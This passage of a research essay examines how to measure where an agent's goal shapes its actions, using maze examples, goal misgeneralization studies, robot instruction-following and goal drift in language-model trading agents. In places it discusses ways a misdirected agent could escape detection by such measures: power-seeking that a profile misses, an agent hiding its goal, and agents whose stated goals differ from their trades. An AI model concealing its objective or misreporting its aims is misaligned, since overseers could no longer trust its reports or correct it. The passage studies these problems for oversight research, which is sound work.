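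The table shows the value of each measure in the maze. The open-floor cell is eight moves from the goal, the corridor cell is four, and the junction is three. The action values assume that the agent makes no later mistakes.

| Measure | Open floor | Corridor | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal information used | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Necessary goal information at the same reward | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
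| Loss when the default replaces the policy | 0 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Best minus average action value (Huang and colleagues) | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.097 |
| Lazy-gap with the goal-averaged default (Jacq and colleagues) | 0 | 0.003 | 0.077 |
| Cost of a random move (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.130 |

The value rule and the random-move cost rank the junction first, but they score the corridor almost three-quarters as high. A wasted move delays the agent whatever its goal, and the delay reduces its return more when the goal is near. By the value rule, a dead-end cell one move from the goal would score 0.098, as much as the junction. These measures are useful for finding where a wasted move hurts the agent most, but they can't show whether the agent is choosing between goals.

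The answers to the two questions can differ even more for robots. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, score a state by the worst loss that a small error in the action can cause. They freeze a policy trained by imitation and train an adversary to perturb its actions within a small fixed limit. When a robot had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, the score peaked just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. The value rule of Huang and colleagues missed this phase and peaked during contact, because it averages over all actions, including wild ones that the robot would never take. In a version of the maze for a wheeled robot, the score of Ciftci, Kang and colleagues would be high at a narrow corridor entrance, where a slight error means hitting the wall, and could be low at a wide junction, where a slight error does not turn a left into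 a right. Goal information would be low at the entrance and high at the junction.

### Pivotal steps in language-model reasoning

Researchers who train language models look for similar states, mainly to decide which parts of a long output deserve attention. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls a position in the text a decision point if the entropy of the next token (a word or piece of a word) is above a threshold. *CARL* (2025) samples several actions from a language-model agent in a state and treats high entropy as a sign that the state is critical. This rule is the opposite of the entropy rule for robots, and in the maze it picks out the junction, where the entropy is 0.47 bits.

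By the definition of goal information, these 0.47 bits are the default policy's 1 bit of entropy minus the 0.53 bits of goal information. If the agent learned to always turn correctly, they would fall to zero and the junction would drop off the list, while the goal information there would rise to 1 bit. High entropy therefore marks places where an agent is still unsure which action to take. These are sensible places to train it, but they may not be where its goal matters most.

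Hesitation may also have no effect on the outcome, and mixed outcomes may have nothing to do with the present action. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, separate the two by sampling in two layers. They stop an episode at one model call, sample several actions there, and then replay the rest of the episode several times after each action. The total variance of the reward splits into

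variance between the actions' average rewards + average variance after a given action

Only the first part is useful for training. In one group of episodes, the model gave the same clean refusal every time, yet the reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later.

One test of the method used tasks where a tool the model needs is missing at first and becomes available one turn later. For the model Gemma, the first part of the variance was 0.027 in the turn after the tool appeared and 0.010 in the turn before. Training only the later turn raised accuracy from 14% to 28.3%, and training only the earlier one lowered it to 9.5%. On tasks with a missing argument, the method selected the earlier turn, and training it raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3%, against 44.5% for the later turn. This result is weaker because the two turns differ by only 2.8 points. In the maze, with the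 goal fixed, the variance between actions is 0.0021 at the junction, 0.0003 in the corridor and 0 on the open floor. Like entropy, this variance would be 0 at the junction for an agent that never took the wrong turn.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) look for the sentences that steer a model's reasoning. For each sentence in 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that restarted just before it. They compared the final answers, counting only restarts whose new sentence had a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most. When they interrupted the model after each sentence and forced an answer, calculations seemed to matter most. The two results are compatible, because a calculation can be necessary for the answer and still follow automatically from an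 earlier plan.

If we treat the goal the agent reaches as its "answer", this method would score every cell in the maze near zero, because an agent that takes one wrong turn walks back and reaches the same goal later. The junction would stand out if a one-way door closed behind the agent. The method therefore measures whether a step changes which goal the agent reaches, while goal swapping measures whether the agent's choice of step depends on its goal.

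A language model may also choose an action well before its text states the choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action an agent would take if it had to act at each point in its reasoning. In 753 decisions where the text stated a commitment to an action, the agent's preference had almost always settled beforehand, by a median of 523 tokens. Changing the goal in the prompt while keeping all the reasoning up to the stated choice would therefore probably leave the action unchanged, because the old goal has already shaped the text the model is reading. The researcher has to swap the goal before the preference forms and let the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning.

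## Whether a profile shows where the objective steers the agent

An agent's objective is whatever its behaviour is directed at, which may not be the goal it was given. An overseer would like to know where the objective affects the agent's actions, because a different objective would have made the agent act differently there. A goal-information profile is an obvious candidate for showing this. If a researcher swaps the goal in a saved state and changes nothing else, any change in the action probabilities must come from the goal input. The profile therefore shows where that input has a causal effect, and the researcher can compute it without examining the network's internals.

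Looking inside the network can mislead, because an agent may hold information that it doesn't act on. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grid mazes written as text. A small classifier found the goal's square from the model's internal activations in 83% to 99% of cases, though it also marked neighbouring squares. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes three cases in a similar maze where the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Starting the test from the action avoids mistaking information the agent has for information it uses.

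Experiments with simulated robots support this, since instructions mattered most where several goals called for different actions in the same state. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat the instruction ℓ as the goal and the camera view v as the state, so their I(ℓ;a|v) is goal information. They trained one model with instructions and one without, on four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. In three sets, each scene goes with one task, and success rates were 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% without instructions and 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% with them. In the fourth set, ten tasks share a scene, and the success rate was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them.

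All this concerns the goal *input*. There are four reasons to doubt that it carries over to the objective.

### Steps that serve every goal

The profile shows where different goals lead to different actions, not where a goal motivates an action. Any step that helps with all the goals scores zero, as on the stem of the T. In one of the mazes of Arghal and colleagues, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, but a profile over goal squares beyond the door would be zero at the key.

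This matters for safety because the steps that help with the most goals include gathering resources and keeping options open. Langosco, Koch and colleagues warn in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a capable system with the wrong goal may seek power because it is useful for reaching that goal. If power were equally useful for every goal in the comparison, the profile would be blank at the states where the agent sought it.

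The best reply is that these steps are in the default policy, which the researcher has already computed. The identity for defaults shows how to measure them. If q gives every action the same probability, then

average KL(π ‖ q) = goal information + KL(π₀ ‖ q)

At each state on the stem of the T, the left-hand side is 2 bits, all from the default. At the junction it is also 2 bits, but only 1 comes from the default, which rules out going up or back down. The other is goal information. The total over the eight moves is 16 bits, of which the profile contains 1.

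The other 15 bits are not evidence of purpose by themselves, because an agent that walks into the same wall forever also scores 2 bits per move. To separate purpose from habit, the researcher has to test the agent with a goal that the step doesn't serve. Suppose a passage runs back from the start of the T to a third goal, as likely as the other two. The start cell then scores 0.92 bits. Agents with the third goal never enter the rest of the stem, so those cells still score zero under the p(g|s) weighting. But the researcher can give an agent the third goal and place it in one of those cells. If the agent turns round, its walk up the stem depended on where its goal was. If it keeps going up, the walk was a habit or served some other objective.

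Arghal and colleagues ran a test of this kind by removing the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them passed the key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Its tendency to go for the key did not depend entirely on the task, and a profile over goal squares could not have shown this.

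Another way to find option-preserving steps is to measure what the agent can bring about. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) defines an agent's effective empowerment as the mutual information between its action and a later state, averaged over the states it visits. For a perfect agent on the T, the mutual information is also 1 bit at the junction and zero elsewhere, because an action that is certain carries no information. Picking up a key would raise the measure only afterwards, when the agent's choices lead to more places than before, so a researcher would have to look for steps after which it rises.

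### When the agent pursues something else

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before.

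CoinRun agents receive no separate goal input, but the coin's position can serve as the goal because a researcher can move the coin without changing the rest of the picture. The profile would be nearly flat, even though the agent is competent. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought that even this small difference might only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

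A flat profile with competent behaviour suggests that the agent has another objective, but doesn't identify it. In CoinRun the objective could have been moving right or reaching the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But its critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall, so a researcher who used the critic to work out which actions served the agent's objective would have got the wrong answer.

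Incompetence can also produce a flat profile. To distinguish it from pursuit of a goal, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent was heading for some square, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. Each explanation is a weighted mixture of many candidates, and the comparison favors the mixture that gives the path the higher probability. In a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the other, so the goal explanation was almost certain. For a policy that had memorized one path and got lost elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability of a goal was 7%. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments. An agent that conceals its goal, such as one trained to hide it from an observer, could also produce a flat profile.

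In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a related agent from Langosco and colleagues, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner region. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, focusing on the "decision square", where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time from three distances, including the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. So the agent seems to have had two objectives and to have chosen between them partly by how close the cheese looked. A profile averaged over mazes would mix cases where the cheese's position matters with cases where it doesn't.

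They then examined the network's internals and found 11 of 128 channels in one layer that tracked the cheese. Replacing the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes. Using activity from a maze with the cheese in the *same* place changed it in 11%, so the channels also carry a little information about other things. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding place in the maze. These edits show how the cheese's position reaches the action, which a profile cannot show. But moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than any edit to the channels, so the 11 channels are not the whole mechanism, and moving the cheese was the more complete test of the goal's total effect.

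Robots that ignore their instructions show the same pattern with a real goal input. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets 50 new tasks in the existing LIBERO scenes, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background.

| Model | Success with the usual instruction | Success with no instruction | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the old task |
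|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The robot might have failed the new task simply because it had never learned it. Its competent performance of the old task is the evidence that the instruction had little effect. Inability also doesn't explain all the failures, because average success in one group of tasks rose from 20% to 40% when Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task used.

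Their remedy uses something very like the default policy. They run the model alongside a version that cannot read the instruction, and exaggerate the difference between the two:

a = a₀ + ω (a₁ − a₀)

where a₁ is the movement with the instruction, a₀ is the movement without it, and ω sets the strength. With a separately trained a₀, π0.5 performed the new task 21.7% of the time and the old one 36.2%. This is the reverse of a goal-information penalty, which moves the agent *towards* its default.

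The opposite error is to take a high profile as evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, changed either the instruction or the scene in 381 trials with π0.5. The robot carried out the old task in 52% of trials, another task from its training in 15%, and roughly what the new situation required in 27%. Where many tasks shared a scene, a new instruction often led the robot to carry out the wrong familiar task. Goal information would be high in such a scene because the instruction changes the action, but the robot isn't trying to follow the instruction.

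The same researchers also replaced the robot's internal record of the scene and instruction with the record for another task. The arm then ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, but it never completed the other task. So an input can redirect an agent without giving it the ability or the aim to reach the corresponding goal.

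A researcher can answer this second objection by recording which goal the agent reaches for each goal supplied. Relabelling the goals changes whether the two match, but it doesn't change the goal information. If the researcher suspects that the agent is pursuing a particular object or place instead, they can move it and see whether the agent follows, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall. This test can't rule out objectives that nobody has thought to test.

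More varied training can also remove the ambiguity. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level went on to find coins anywhere.

### Agents with no goal input

Many agents are trained on one reward and have no goal input, so whatever objective they have is in their weights. Van Dijk and colleagues note that even in animals, behaviour that looks goal-oriented doesn't imply an explicit representation of a goal.

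One substitute is to train several agents on different rewards and treat the reward as the goal. Training involves chance, so two agents with the same reward may pass a pillar on different sides. With one agent for each of two rewards, the estimate at the pillar would average 0.5 bits even if the agents chose sides at random. Ten agents for each reward reduce this error to about 0.04 bits but require twenty training runs. The result describes what the training process tends to produce, so it may miss a quirk of the particular agent someone intends to use.

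The other substitute works with a single agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is computed for a candidate utility function as follows.

1. For each level of utility an agent could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. In a maze, these policies have the exponential form π_β ∝ exp(βU), where U also takes account of how random the later moves are, and β sets how competent the agent is.
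2. Choose the β whose policy best predicts the agent's actual moves.
3. Score how much better this prediction is than a random guess:

MEG = max_β E Σ [ log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|) ], summed over moves

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its move has an average log-probability of −0.50, and a random guess has −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, MEG is 0.69 nats. If the goal is the side the cheese is on, these values equal the mouse's goal information, which is 0.28 bits for the first mouse and 1 bit for the second.

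The two measures differ in longer tasks. For an agent with a goal input, MEG needs a utility function that depends on the goal as well as on what happens. Expanding the logarithms then gives, for each move,

goal information + KL(π₀ ‖ random policy) − KL(π ‖ π_β)

averaged over states and goals. The second term includes the purposes that all goals share, and the third removes whatever the utility function fails to predict. A perfect agent on the T scores 2 bits on every move, including those on the stem. MEG therefore answers the first objection, but it is no map of decision states, since every cell scores the same. It also helps with the second objection. For the CoinRun agent, a utility function that rewards the coin predicts badly once the agent has run past it, while one that rewards moving right predicts well throughout.

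MEG doesn't show whether an agent wants something for itself or as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the agent's choices can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For example, an agent that aims at next week's result, and can affect it only through tomorrow's, scores at least as high for tomorrow's. An agent that reliably avoids a goal also scores as high as one that reliably reaches it, though they point out that multiplying the score by the sign of the agent's advantage over a random policy would fix this.

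They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows by ten columns where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. They scored policies against the true reward, and then against the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

| Policy | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, two goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
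| Optimal, three goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random on 10% of moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random on 50% of moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random on 90% of moves | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Easier goals mostly give lower scores for the true reward, because more policies do well on them and success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for the goal. The score for the best utility function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its behavior better. The best-scoring utility function is therefore not the reward that shaped the agent, which is a reason for caution. In the first row, the best function found scores lower than the true reward, so the search probably missed better ones. MacDermott and colleagues say the search gives only a lower bound.

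The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 when one move in ten is random is surprisingly steep. This is probably because π_β makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent errs as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The forum post *Goal-directedness* describes the general problem of confusing goals with competence. When a wasp gets caught in a sugar-water trap, the theory that it wanted to be in the trap predicts its behaviour better than the theory that it wanted sugar. The post proposes adding the agent's limits to the explanation, such as a short planning horizon or false beliefs. Goal information has a similar weakness, since a junction score of 0.53 bits may come from an agent that doesn't care much about its goal or from one that often misjudges the turn.

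MEG also depends on the choice of variables. A policy with no randomness looks perfectly directed at its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless. The researcher must also be able to run other policies in the agent's environment, which goal swapping doesn't require.

### Which goals the researcher compares

Two researchers can get different but correct profiles from the same agent if they compare different goals. Suppose one studies a perfect agent on the T and compares goals at the two ends of the bar. The junction scores 1 bit. The other compares two goals in the left arm, one in the middle cell and one in the last. Both goals require a left turn, so the junction scores 0, and the decision state is the middle cell, where the agent stops for one goal and continues for the other.

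The problem is worse when each scene in the training data comes with only one task. Lian and colleagues point out that I(ℓ;a|v) cannot exceed H(ℓ|v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. Both are zero in this case, so a profile that weights goals by p(g|s) would be zero everywhere, whether the robot used its instructions or ignored them. Fang and colleagues could tell the difference because they gave the robots instructions that didn't normally go with the scene. *CAST* (2025) adds such instructions to the training data, with matching actions, at points where a robot could have done something else.

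No set of goals is neutral, but a researcher can remove the dependence on how often each goal comes up by reporting the highest score that any weighting of the goals gives. If three goals are in the left arm and one is in the right, all equally likely, the junction scores 0.81 bits. Giving the right-hand goal half of the weight raises the score to its maximum, 1 bit. The maximum measures how strongly the goals in the set can affect the action. Adding goals never lowers it, so the agent's action can depend on its goal at least this much. If the maximum is zero, the agent does the same thing for every goal in the set, but it may act differently for a goal outside it.

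### Language-model agents

Nobody appears to have published a goal-information profile of a language-model agent. The closest experiments change the agent's instructed goal or test how well it pursues a given goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt told some agents to maximize profits and others to minimize carbon emissions. News articles and emails then pressed each agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score is the fall, compared with a run without pressure, in the share of the budget invested in stocks serving the assigned goal. With a plain prompt, scores for four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt telling the agent to ignore the other objective completely reduced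 drift for every model and both goals.

In this design, stocks that serve one goal don't serve the other, so every purchase is a possible decision state. The drift score adds up the purchases over the run, so it doesn't show at which purchase the goal stopped mattering. Comparing the two groups quarter by quarter would show this, because goal information would be zero wherever agents with opposite goals bought the same stocks in the same situation.

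The four models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports tests of newer models, among which prompt wording affected GPT-5-Mini most. GPT-5-Mini strayed from its goal when the prompt did not make clear whether to spend the whole budget, including stocks it already held, and kept to its goal when the prompt was explicit. Under the vaguer prompt, agents often wrote messages that agreed with their goal but made trades that did not. An agent's own statement of its goal is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its actions.

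A profile can't distinguish weak pursuit of a goal from lack of skill, but tests of goal-directedness try to. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's abilities from subtasks and then checks whether the model uses them fully in a larger task. Most models didn't, especially when they had to gather information.

Arghal and colleagues used the model's internal map of the maze for the same purpose. GPT-OSS-20B made the best move 97% of the time in grids seven squares wide and 79% of the time in grids fifteen squares wide. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been optimal in the maze that their classifier reconstructed from the model's activations. This suggests that many errors come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the 58% needs to be compared with a baseline, because one or two of the four moves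 are usually optimal in any maze, so perhaps a quarter to a half of the wrong moves would be optimal even in a random map.

Working backwards from actions to values has been harder. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* fitted a value to each state of a single maze to predict the same model's moves. On states left out of the fitting, the values predicted 29.2% of the moves the model made when forced to act without reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They predicted 45.2% of the moves it made after reasoning. The values were restricted to a simple function of the model's activations, so a richer function might predict more.

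That maze would be a good place for a first profile. The goal is one symbol in the text, so a researcher can move it without changing anything else. The model sees only the current grid and whether it holds the key, so no memory of an earlier goal can interfere. The maze has 39 open cells, with 38 possible goals for each. Sampling the model's reasoning and action 20 times for every pair would take about 30,000 samples, and the resulting estimate of goal information would be too high by up to roughly 0.1 bits.

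The trading agents would be harder to measure because the old goal shapes their transcripts, as it shapes a model's reasoning. When Arike and colleagues had agents pursue a temporary goal before returning to their main one, a longer temporary phase made them drift more afterwards.
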